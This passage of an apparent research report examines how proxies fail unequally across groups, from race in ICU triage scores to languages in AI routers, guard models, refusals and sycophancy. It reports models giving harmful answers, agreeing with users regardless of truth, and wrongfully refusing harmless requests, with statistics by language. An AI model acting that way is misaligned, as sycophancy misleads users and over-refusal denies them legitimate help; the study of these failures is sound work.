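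The kidney component may explain part of the error because it depends on creatinine, a waste product in the blood whose level tends to be higher in Black patients than in other patients with the same kidney function. But Black patients were more likely to die than White patients with the same score for blood platelets, so the components don't all err in the same direction. Miller and colleagues could not establish the cause.

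The researchers then raised the cut-offs for Black patients by 2 points, the amount needed to equalize the odds of death among everyone who qualified. By that measure, the strictest system would have wrongly denied top priority in up to 2,601 admissions of Black patients, or 15.6%.

That figure probably overestimates how many people would unfairly lose a bed. Two patients competing for the last bed are both near the cut-off, so they should be compared with each other rather than by the averages of everyone above it. Before adjusting for hospital, 10.9% of Black patients and 12.4% of White patients with scores of 6 to 8 died. The gap between White patients who scored 0 to 5 and those who scored 6 to 8 was much larger, at 3.8% against 12.4%. A 2-point allowance would put a Black patient who scored 7 ahead of a White patient who scored 6, even though the White patient's chances of survival may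 well have been as good or better. Obermeyer and colleagues' simulation avoids this problem because it compares patients at the cut-off.

Other studies support the general finding. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* describes research on 166,751 intensive care patients in which SOFA and two similar scores predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients. Miller and colleagues' data predated the pandemic, but two later studies examined COVID-19 patients. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients in one Connecticut health system were more likely to have a SOFA score of 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores for Black patients in that system, but no significant difference in deaths.

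### Confidence as a sign of difficulty

Routers that try a small model first often use its confidence in its answer to decide whether to escalate to a larger model. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues tested how well this works across languages in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (October 2026). They paired a small model (1 to 1.7 billion parameters) with a larger one (3 to 4 billion) from each of three open model families, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. Each pair answered the same multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Each language had 900 questions on reading comprehension, 658 on academic knowledge and reasoning, and 204 that asked for the topic of a text.

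The confidence signal is the margin

m = p(first choice) − p(second choice),

where p is the probability that the small model gives to an answer. The router puts the questions in all four languages into one list and escalates those with the smallest margins until it has used up its budget, for example half of all questions.

Low confidence is useful only if it picks out errors that the larger model would correct. Hossen and colleagues measure this with the *AUC*, here the chance that a correctable error has a smaller margin than another question picked at random. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average AUC was 0.705 for topics, 0.612 for reading and 0.510 for knowledge and reasoning.

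With half the questions escalated, the router beat random escalation by 2.5 to 5.6 percentage points on topics and by 1.4 to 4.7 points on reading. On knowledge and reasoning, it did no better than chance for two of the three families, because the small models were often confident in wrong answers. Even among the fifth of answers with the highest confidence, 63% to 86% were wrong. The larger models could have corrected many mistakes on this task, but the margin did not identify which ones.

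The router also escalated some languages much more often than others. Across the nine combinations of task and model family, the gap between the most and least escalated languages ranged from 3.43 to 30.33 percentage points. English had the lowest average escalation rate, 43.98% compared with 50% overall. It was the least escalated language in five of the nine combinations, Bangla in three and Urdu in one.

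A low escalation rate is not necessarily unfair, since the small models were better at English and so had fewer errors to correct. We can check this using the results by language. For the reading task, this table shows how many points of accuracy the larger model adds if it answers every question, next to the percentage of questions the router escalated.

| Language | Qwen3: gain | Qwen3: escalated | Llama 3.2: gain | Llama 3.2: escalated |
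|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16.1 | 28.3 | 35.9 | 41.9 |
| Bangla | 30.4 | 55.3 | 23.3 | 67.7 |
| Hindi | 27.4 | 58.7 | 22.9 | 42.6 |
| Urdu | 29.2 | 57.7 | 24.2 | 47.9 |

With Qwen3, the router escalated questions roughly as it should to get the most correct answers. English questions stood to gain about half as much from the larger model as questions in the other languages, and the router escalated them about half as often. With Llama 3.2, the router escalated English questions least often, even though they stood to gain the most. Bangla and Urdu questions stood to gain almost the same amount, yet the router escalated Bangla questions 20 points more often. These are averages, so they don't show which questions deserved the larger model. But it is hard to see how the questions themselves could justify the difference between Bangla and Urdu, because the researchers asked the same ones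 in both languages.

The margin can also be less reliable in one language than in another. On the reading task, Qwen3's margin separated the errors that the larger model would correct from all other questions with an AUC of 0.785 in English and 0.618 in Bangla.

### What equal quotas do

Hossen and colleagues also tried *equal quotas*, in which the router ranks each language's questions separately and escalates the same share from each language. This guarantees allocation parity, and it reduced accuracy very little. Overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the single list in seven of the nine combinations. In the other two, equal quotas were 0.69 points less accurate and 0.38 points more accurate, respectively.

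With Llama 3.2 and half the questions escalated, equal quotas took 4.8% less time than sending everything to the larger model, while the single list took only 0.9% less. The single list saved so little because every escalated question runs through both models and the router tended to escalate long ones.

But they did not bring the languages' results closer together. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the nine combinations:

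| Language | Escalated under the single list | Accuracy, single list | Accuracy, equal quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.98 | 61.11 | 62.46 |
| Bangla | 53.04 | 49.06 | 48.50 |
| Hindi | 50.85 | 51.86 | 51.60 |
| Urdu | 52.14 | 47.91 | 47.56 |

Equal quotas moved escalations from the three languages with the worse results to English, so the average gap between English and Urdu grew from 13.2 to 14.9 points. Accuracy for the worst-served language fell in five of the nine combinations, stayed the same in three and rose in one.

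The models in the study are far smaller than those that large providers run. They picked from a list of answers without any reasoning, and confidence is harder to measure in a long written reply. The gaps may therefore differ in size in commercial routers. The study is better evidence that the same signal can be inaccurate for different languages depending on the model and the task, so a provider can't assume which language will be at a disadvantage.

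### When the first safety check misses a language

Errors in a proxy do more damage in safety checking, where a request that the first stage fails to notice never reaches the second. Suppose a small classifier escalates 95% of harmful requests in language A but only 60% in language B, and a large guard model then catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives in either language. Leaving aside whatever the answering model refuses by itself, the system catches

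0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% in A and 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% in B.

Now the provider uses much more compute on the second stage, raising its catch rate to 99%. The totals become 94.1% for A and 59.4% for B, which can't rise above 60% however much compute the second stage gets. Speakers of both languages are better protected, but the gap between them has grown from 31.5 to 34.7 points. The share of harmful requests that get through falls by more than half in A, from 14.5% to 5.9%, but only from 46% to 40.6% in B.

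Rejecting the improvement because it widens the gap would protect fewer people in both languages. But the wider gap suggests that the provider upgraded the wrong stage. If the provider instead lowered the classifier's threshold in language B so that it escalated 85% of harmful requests there, the system would catch 76.5% of them without any change to the guard model. The classifier would also escalate 20% of all requests in B, up from 5%. If the second stage uses 100 times as much compute as the first, the average request in B would take 21 units instead of 6. But if B makes up 2% of all traffic, the average over all users would rise only from 6 to 6.3.

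This also blocks more harmless requests from ordinary speakers of B. If the guard model wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless requests it examines, about 0.4% of all their harmless requests would fail, up from about 0.1%. Training the classifier on more text in B could raise the catch rate without blocking more of these requests, but would take longer.

For some harms, the average over languages is a poor measure of protection. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the language with the weakest safeguards, using translation software if necessary, so everyone's safety depends on that language. A person in distress who writes in language B usually can't switch to one with better safeguards.

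A provider may not know it has this problem, because its records contain only the harmful requests it noticed. To estimate how many it missed, it could also run the second stage on a random 1% of the requests the classifier let through. With the compute figures above, this would raise average compute from 6 units to about 7. If the guard model is also weak in the language, only human readers can identify what both stages missed.

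### How guard models perform in different languages

The example assumes that the large guard model works equally well in both languages. Tests suggest this is too optimistic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems (a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models) on hate speech in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the test cases. Some are hateful statements without slurs or insults, and others are harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as those that quote it to condemn it.

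Two of the guard models are versions of Qwen3Guard, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, so comparing them gives some idea of what more safety compute achieves. The table gives percentages for four of the languages. The Hindi is in Latin letters, as people often type it online.

| Language | Hate missed, small model | Hate missed, large model | Harmless flagged, small model | Harmless flagged, large model |
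|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.0 | 8.6 | 41.3 | 26.2 |
| German | 33.1 | 15.9 | 49.9 | 31.0 |
| Arabic | 49.7 | 63.4 | 43.4 | 28.7 |
| Hindi | 72.1 | 77.1 | 22.7 | 19.9 |

In English and German, the larger model flags fewer harmless sentences and misses less hate. In Arabic and Hindi, it also flags fewer harmless sentences but misses more hate. In the other nine languages, the average AUC, which here measures how well a model ranks hateful statements above harmless ones, rises from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic it rises only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stays at 0.54, so in these two languages the larger model is mostly just less likely to flag anything. Native speakers could tell the cases apart, with a balanced accuracy of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

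The third guard model, PolyGuard, was trained on all 11 languages but still did badly in these two. In Arabic it flagged 69% of harmless sentences, more than in any other language, and missed 15.9% of hateful ones, compared with 0.7% in English. People who write in Arabic would therefore get more wrongful refusals and less protection from the same system.

Hindi also shows how an audit that measures only one kind of error can mislead. All three guard models flag fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language. A provider that published only its false alarm rate could present Hindi speakers as the group it treats best, even though its guard model hardly reacts to Hindi.

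Some of the spread between languages is chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, a test with 100 cases per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and the worst. In their own data, chance would produce a gap of about 23.5 points in the share of hate that the 8-billion-parameter model misses, but the observed gap was 68.6 points. They also used the guard models for something other than their intended job of judging requests to a chatbot, and all three researchers have ties to a company that develops rival detection methods. But the test cases are public, and the gaps in Arabic and Hindi are too large to attribute to either of these problems.

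*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tests guard models, which flag unsafe chatbot requests, in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Zulu. The researchers built about 2,000 prompts for each language, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts set in the same local situations. A language model wrote the prompts in English, and native speakers labelled them and checked the translations. The researchers scored each model with F1, which falls when a model misses harm or raises false alarms. Nearly half of the models scored 53.1% or less. Random guessing would score about 50%, since half the prompts were unsafe.

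Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mostly by missing harm, while most of the other guard models erred mostly by flagging harmless prompts. One provider could therefore under-protect Hausa speakers while another wrongly refused their requests, depending on which guard model each used.

Size was again a poor guide to performance. ShieldGemma did better with 9 billion parameters than with 27 billion. Azime and colleagues trained a guard model with only 270 million parameters on their own data, and it was competitive with models up to 30 times as large. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because its training prompts came from the same process as the test prompts, although the situations were new. The result still suggests that a provider could protect these users better with less compute per request if it first paid for data in their languages.

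### Should the cut-off differ between groups?

Equal quotas in effect give each language its own confidence cut-off, just as Miller and colleagues' adjustment gives Black patients their own SOFA cut-off. Both look like unequal treatment. The defence is that people should face the same standard for what matters, and that this can require different standards for the proxy. A router could, for example, escalate a request whenever

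E[gain | margin, language] ≥ t,

that is, whenever the larger model's expected improvement, given the confidence margin and the language, reaches a threshold t that is the same for everyone. If a margin of 0.3 usually means a gain of 20 points in Urdu and 10 in Bangla, then the cut-off for the margin has to differ. Moslem and Kelleher describe a router for machine translation, RouteLMT, that predicts the improvement itself instead of the difficulty of the text.

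Equal quotas don't meet this standard because they ignore how much escalation would help. In the reading test with Qwen3, they moved escalations from languages that stood to gain about 30 points to English, which stood to gain 16 and already had the best results. Someone who wants the most correct answers and someone who gives priority to the worst off would both object to this. With Llama 3.2, the two would disagree, because English stood to gain the most but already had the best results. Quotas make most sense when a provider has evidence that its signal is unreliable but doesn't know in which direction.

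Separate cut-offs also don't help when a score ranks requests badly. The toxicity classifier that Sabadin and colleagues tested gave a typical harmless sentence a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a cut-off of 0.5 in both languages, it missed 54% of French hate and 25% of Portuguese hate, and flagged 42% of harmless French sentences and 58% of harmless Portuguese ones. Lowering the French cut-off would catch more hate but also flag more harmless sentences, and the classifier would still be barely better than chance at telling the two apart in French.

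The most serious objection to group cut-offs is that they judge people by their group. A White patient with a score of 6 who loses a bed to a Black patient with a score of 7 can fairly say that race decided it. The score misjudges Black patients on average, but it may not have misjudged this one. Cut-offs by language are easier to defend. The language directly affects how well the signal works, and it is part of the request, so the provider doesn't have to guess anything about the person.

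Ignoring groups is not a safe alternative. Kusner and Loftus, in a 2020 comment in Nature, call this "fairness through unawareness" and point out that the remaining data often carry the same bias. The hospital software excluded race and was biased anyway. Replacing the proxy is better when possible. Obermeyer and colleagues' own predictors also left out race, yet the one that predicted illness selected nearly twice as many Black patients as the one that predicted cost. Detecting a bad proxy need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a detection method on the same choice between cost and illness, and a sample of 1,024 patients was enough.

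Even a provider with good measurements has to decide what to equalise across groups. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* defines *equalized odds* as having the same rates of correct and false alarms in every group. Suppose a guard model catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones in each of two languages. If 1% of requests in the first language are harmful, about 31% of its flags are correct. If only 0.1% are harmful in the second, about 4% are. A flag is therefore much stronger evidence of harm in the first language. As long as the shares of harmful requests differ, a guard model that raises false alarms can't equalise both the error rates and the share of flags that are correct.

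For refusals, equal error rates seem the better aim. Attackers may favour a language because a provider's filters are weak in it, which raises the share of harmful requests in that language. If the provider required a flag to mean the same in every language, it would refuse requests in that language on weaker evidence, and ordinary speakers would get more wrongful refusals because of what strangers had asked. Using the weaker evidence only to trigger a closer check is much easier to justify, provided that the check works in their language.

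## Weaker protection and wrongful refusal across languages

Besides using guard models, providers train the model that writes the answer to refuse some requests. How reliably it refuses varies with the language of the request, but languages don't follow a simple ranking with English at the top.

### Two failures and their victims

Researchers measure under-protection and wrongful refusal with separate rates:

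under-protection = harmful answers ÷ requests that call for protection

wrongful refusal = refusals ÷ harmless requests

If a model is simply more cautious in one language than in another, speakers of that language get fewer harmful answers and more wrongful refusals. If the model is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in that language, they can get more of both.

Under-protection can hurt the user or somebody else. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, mentions tests in Hausa, a West African language, in which one of OpenAI's downloadable models recommended toxic local products as safe. Such answers endanger the user, while a model that helps someone stalk a former partner endangers a person outside the conversation. Wrongful refusal mostly hurts the user, but it can also harm others, such as a patient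 whose nurse can't find out the safe dose of a drug.

The victims also differ in how they can respond. A user who is refused knows something went wrong and can look elsewhere. Someone who has read that a poison is harmless has no reason to complain until it is too late, and the former partner may never learn that a model was involved.

### Fewer harmful answers, more refusals

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February of that year, gives both rates by language. The company sent the model single requests on 15 sensitive topics in seven languages. These are the percentages of harmful requests that got a harmful answer and of harmless requests that the model refused:

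| Language | Harmful answers | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Russian | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| French | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Korean | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Hindi | 0.22 | 1.06 |
| Arabic | 0.13 | 1.09 |

Arabic speakers got about a seventh as many harmful answers as English speakers but three times as many wrongful refusals. Except in Russian, where results were at least as good as in English on both measures, languages with fewer harmful answers tended to have more wrongful refusals. This looks like a difference in caution between languages, and Anthropic interprets it similarly.

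All these rates are low, and Anthropic gives no error margins by language, so the order of languages in the middle of the table means little. The pattern also varies by model. With the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, harmful answers were rarest in English (1.4%) and most common in Korean (2.9%).

Still, the extra caution burdens Arabic speakers who ask innocent questions. If it spares other Arabic speakers bad advice, the group also benefits. It does much less to protect third parties, because their safety depends on the language in which the model is least cautious, in this case English.

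Anthropic tested the same seven languages for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, but the model's *System Card* (2026) reports only totals. Adding the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude gets on Anthropic's website, cut harmful answers from 3.35% to 0.80% and raised wrongful refusals from 0.59% to 1.54%. That may well be a good tradeoff, but the totals don't show whether the extra refusals were spread evenly across the seven languages or concentrated in two or three.

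Swahili speakers have had the opposite experience with GPT-5.2. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, had that model and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash complete 4,900 sentences about social groups, with openings such as "A refugee is known for", in English and in Swahili. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of them in English and none in Swahili. Gemini refused none in either language. Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. (The paper gives 17.8% as the refusal rate for "Black person", but this seems to be a share of all refusals, since it matches 30 out of 169. With 50 sentences per group, 30 refusals would be a rate of 60%.)

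The three researchers count these refusals as wrongful because they consider the sentences neutral, which is debatable. A sentence that begins "A Black person tends to" is easily completed with a stereotype, and their judge model found stereotypes in more than 40% of GPT-5.2's completions in both languages. On race, the share was 39.2% in English and 51.2% in Swahili.

The refusals may account for most of this difference. The reported statistics imply about 600 sentences on race in each language. If the judge counted the 104 refusals as free of stereotypes, about 47% of the race sentences that GPT-5.2 completed in English contained a stereotype, which is much closer to the Swahili figure. In that case, the model's stereotypes were similar in both languages, but refusals sometimes kept them out of its English output. Swahili speakers received the stereotypes without the refusals, and those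 stereotypes harm the people described whether or not they speak Swahili.

The Swahili prompts came from Google's translation software, and native speakers found errors in them, including wrong names for some groups. These errors weaken the comparison of stereotypes more than the count of refusals, because scattered errors can hardly explain why none of 4,900 prompts led to a refusal.

### Suffering both failures

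In *IndicSafe* (2026), Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Odia and Urdu. Their team wrote 500 prompts in English on topics such as caste, religion, politics and health, and native speakers translated them. About two-thirds of the prompts were harmful, a quarter were harmless, and the rest were deliberately ambiguous. GPT-4o labelled 50.5% of the 60,000 answers safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous. The table gives the percentages for five of the models, over all languages and prompts.

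| Model | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6 | 27.1 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.7 | 16.1 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.5 | 35.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 49.5 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

Mistral-7B, a small and old model, gave its users unsafe answers to nearly half of the prompts and also refused more often than any other model. In Punjabi, it refused 61.6% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 also refused often, but many of its refusals must have been appropriate, given how many of the prompts were harmful.

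Pattnayak and Chowdhuri instead emphasise that the labels given to one model's answers matched across all translations of a prompt in only 12.8% of cases. This makes the models sound more erratic than they probably are, because agreement across 12 languages is a very strict test. If a model's answers got their usual label 85% of the time in each language, independently of the other languages, all 12 labels would match for only about 14% of prompts (0.85¹² ≈ 0.14).

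The judge's errors also make consistent sets look inconsistent. If GPT-4o mislabelled one answer in 20 at random, this would happen to nearly half of all perfectly consistent sets. Its actual agreement with human annotators was moderate, with a kappa of 0.64 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The "safe" and "refusal" classes also overlap, because a clear refusal to discuss something unsafe fits both definitions. On a looser measure, the models' consistency across languages ranged from 58% for Mistral-7B to 85% for Grok-3.

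The study limited every answer to 200 tokens, which may have put some languages at a disadvantage. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, 200 tokens hold about as much text in Odia as 40 tokens do in English, and about as much in Hindi as 127 do in English. The "ambiguous" class, which includes incomplete answers, was unusually common in Odia, where it reached 53.8% for Qwen. Some Odia speakers may therefore have looked badly served by the models' safety training only because the answers were cut off. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked two tokenizers for text the tokenizers couldn't represent and found none, but that check doesn't measure how much text fits within the limit.

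### Is English the safest language?

Lemofouet and colleagues trace the earlier belief that low-resource languages are always less safe to results such as one from 2023. In that study, harmful requests to GPT-4 succeeded 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones.

A large audit by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (May 2026), *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found more mixed results. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on 315 prompts from an existing safety test, in ten languages. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, and GPT-5.2 judged the resulting answers, about 1.9 million in all.

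A plain failure rate mixes several causes. The model may be careless in general, the prompt may be hard to handle safely in any language, or the language may cause the trouble. The researchers separate these causes with *item response theory*, a method that examiners use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Their formula is

P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

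The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%. The other symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the configuration's general safety.
- δ is how much safer or less safe that configuration is in the language in question.
- β is the prompt's hardness in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty that the language adds to every prompt.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this particular language.
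- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. In an invented case with α = 1, θ = 2 and β = −1, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(3), or about 95%. If another language adds γ = 0.5, the chance falls to 92%, and if the prompt also has τ = 1 in that language, it falls to 82%. Someone who saw only that failures rose from 5% to 18% couldn't tell how much of the rise came from the language as a whole (γ) and how much from the one prompt (τ). The researchers can estimate both because many models answer each prompt and each model answers many prompts. To keep the scale fixed, they pick the 40 prompts that behave most alike across languages and hold τ close to zero for those.

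Even after allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the remaining prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. The largest values of τ clustered in prompts about physical matters such as theft and weapons. A few came from bad translations, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ.

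Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations gave harmful answers most often in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. The pattern is narrower than that count suggests, because these configurations are a handful of models at different settings. Grok gave harmful answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models better fitted the older belief that models are safer in English, and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

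Grok was least safe in English, the language its developers know best. This probably isn't because it misunderstood prompts in other languages and gave harmless answers by accident, since only 2.2% of its answers showed a lack of understanding and correcting for them barely changed the rates. Prompts composed in English may simply work best in English, but then one would expect the GPT models to do worst in English too. The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because that set also relied on translation.

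Zhang, Patel and colleagues have no established explanation for the reversal, but they suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety. Perhaps a company that trains a model to favor helpfulness does most of that training in English, which would make the model least cautious in English. This would fit Grok, the least safe family in the audit, but it fits DeepSeek less well, because DeepSeek's models showed the same reversal and were among the safest.

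Answers in low-resource languages also varied more from one attempt to the next, so two people who ask the same thing in Swahili are less likely to get the same protection than two people who ask in English. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. One was a request for ways to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details for online purchases. A model that wrongly refuses this request still scores as safe.

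National AI safety institutes found similarly mixed results when people judged the answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test run together by institutes and government offices from places including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. They tested two open models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, but don't reveal which model got which results. Annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English, but all were within about 10–15% of the English results. On privacy, however, results in English were worse than in the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on some kinds of harm, so the model could matter more than the language.

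The institutes also compared their annotators with an automated judge. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. They disagreed most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful details, which the automated judge tended to accept. Audits that rely on a judge with this weakness overstate safety, and do so more in some languages than in others. Zhang, Patel and colleagues' results are better supported than most, because two of them labelled 300 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 in 93–97% of cases on whether an answer was safe.

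### What happens before the request

Many of the differences probably begin with the data developers use for safety training and testing. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined 20 datasets that cover Hausa, Swahili or French. They assessed each language in a dataset separately, for a total of 25 language portions, because a dataset can look thorough overall and still have very little in one language. The table shows their findings for six kinds of harm. "Native" means that people wrote the material in the language or researchers collected it in that language, rather than translating it.

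| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted translations only | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native in part | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted translations only | Native |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

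These datasets contain no suicidal messages in Hausa, not even translated ones, so developers can't use them to train a model to recognise such messages or to measure how well it already does. Onuoha and colleagues consider self-harm and sexual content the most urgent gaps, because people often talk about these subjects indirectly, using expressions that a translation from English won't contain.

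The amount of text available in a language explains only part of this. French has far more text than Swahili, yet both have native material on only four of the six kinds of harm. Local priorities can make up for some of the shortage. For example, the native Swahili data on misinformation exist because researchers responded to an election.

Treating two languages the same way doesn't guarantee equal quality either. One project used the same process to produce safety policies in Swahili and Hausa. On an automatic measure of translation quality, the Swahili policies scored 93.3 and the Hausa ones 66.4. The project released the Hausa policies even though its minimum score was 70. The paper for another dataset describes 986 Hausa prompts, but only 300 were available to download.

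This audit covers data that outsiders can use and check, but commercial models have also learned from data that large companies write or buy. One person assigned the ratings for each language portion, so some are open to dispute. Still, there are signs that developers fix what they can measure. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which about 83% of harmful requests in Swahili got an unsafe answer. By 2026, a retest found that newer models had largely solved this problem for single requests. Over whole conversations, the rates of unsafe answers in low-resource languages were still between 42% and 71%. The public data for testing conversations in Hausa and Swahili are almost entirely synthetic.

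A comparison of models with different training gives more direct evidence. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. This is usually a form of under-protection that harms the user. They showed six open models (7 to 24 billion parameters) opinions on 33 topics in 38 languages. Each opinion came with two prewritten replies, one agreeing and the other declining or disagreeing, and they recorded which reply the model rated as more probable.

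All six models favoured agreement more often in five languages that are nearly absent from their training, such as Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource languages. The difference ranged from 11 to 36 percentage points and was about as large for dangerous subjects as for harmless ones. With Qwen 2.5, for example, it was 19.8 points on subjects such as illegal activities and 18.2 points on neutral topics.

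Two models, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, had almost no gap in languages with a moderate amount of data, such as Hindi and Tamil. Their rates differed from those in high-resource languages by +0.8 and −1.0 points. Their developers had trained them specifically for some of those moderate-data languages, and Sarvam-M had the largest gap of any model in the languages outside its training. This is fairly good evidence that training can close a gap without extra reasoning on each request, though the models differ in other ways, including their tokenizers.

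The sycophancy rates are less reliable because the models never wrote an answer. A reply that agrees with the user may repeat more of the user's words, which would make it easier to predict even for a model that is weak in the language. The highest rates may therefore partly reflect poor language ability.

Commercial models may have a milder version of the same problem. The Decoder reported on an analysis by Anthropic in which Claude was warmest in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and questioned users' assumptions more in English and Russian. Someone with a mistaken belief about a medicine needs correction more than affirmation, though warmth is not a failure in itself and many users will prefer it.

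### Would more compute on the request help?

Training seems to be a larger cause of the gap between languages than compute. Models with enough training in a language can avoid the gap at ordinary levels of compute, and some languages have hardly any public training material on some harms. But training also includes decisions about how cautious a model should be, since a lack of data alone can't explain why some models are least safe in English.

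Some evidence also suggests that the compute used on a request matters. Grok's eight non-reasoning configurations gave harmful answers 35.4% of the time in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The averages for all 16 configurations imply rates of about 8.6% and 5.8% for the other eight. The gap between the languages is 16.6 points for the non-reasoning configurations and about 2.8 for the others. If reasoning made the difference, it helped speakers of both languages, especially English speakers, who were less protected without it. But the two groups may be differently trained models, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of compute.

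Anthropic varied the length of reasoning on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. With longer reasoning, harmful answers across all seven languages fell from 0.47% to 0.26%, and wrongful refusals fell from 0.80% to 0.56%. More caution would have reduced harmful answers but increased wrongful refusals. Longer reasoning had that mixed effect on the previous model, Opus 4.5, where harmful answers fell but wrongful refusals rose from 0.74% to 0.93%. The system card reports only combined results for all the languages, so we can't tell whether longer reasoning narrowed the differences between them.

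Providers can also use extra compute for translation. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which translating a text into English before checking it for toxicity worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. They also cite work in which translation changed the meaning of harmful content, so safety systems missed it. A provider could check both the original and the translation, but this would take more compute.

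To find out whether extra compute narrows a gap, a researcher would have to keep the model and the prompts fixed and change only the compute. Let u(L, C) be the share of harmful requests in language L that get a harmful answer when the model spends compute C. For Hausa and English, the gap is

G(C) = u(Hausa, C) − u(English, C).

Extra compute narrows the gap if G is smaller at high reasoning levels than at low ones. The researcher would also need to measure wrongful refusals on the same model, because a model that refuses nearly everything in Hausa would pass this test. Native speakers should write the prompts and judge at least a sample of the answers. Token limits should allow for the longer Hausa text, or the result will partly reflect truncation.

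A report of such a test should give both the gap in percentage points and the ratio between the failure rates, because the gap can mislead on its own. If reasoning cuts the failure rate from 10% to 5% in Hausa and from 4% to 2% in English, the gap halves from 6 points to 3, but a Hausa speaker is still two and a half times as likely to get a harmful answer.

Repeating the test after adding Hausa safety data to training would help separate the causes. If longer reasoning closes most of the gap before the new training, the model already had the knowledge it needed but failed to use it in quick answers. If the gap closes only after the new training, the provider can't fix the problem by spending more compute on each request.

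The experiment would have to be large because current models rarely fail, but it is feasible. At failure rates near 0.5%, measuring a change in the gap with a standard error of 0.1 points requires about 20,000 separate requests for each combination of language and reasoning level. Two languages at two levels would take 80,000 requests. Anthropic ran 140,000 prompts, all in English, in an experimental set of harder safety tests for Opus 4.6.

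## Dialect, education and identity: when a difference is discrimination

People who write in the same language can also get different answers if one of them uses a nonstandard dialect, or mentions leaving school early or being born in Iran. Researchers test whether such details change the answer by keeping the question fixed and varying who seems to be asking it.

### Direct, indirect and merely unequal

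*Direct discrimination* means treating a person worse because of a trait such as race or sex. *Indirect discrimination* means applying a neutral rule that burdens a group without sufficient justification. An employer who refuses to hire women as clerks discriminates directly. Requiring every clerk to be 1.80 metres tall discriminates indirectly, because it excludes most women and clerks don't need to be tall. A rule that firefighters must be able to carry an adult down a ladder also excludes more women than men, but the job justifies it.

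Unequal results alone prove neither kind, since groups may simply ask different questions.

### The same problem in two dialects

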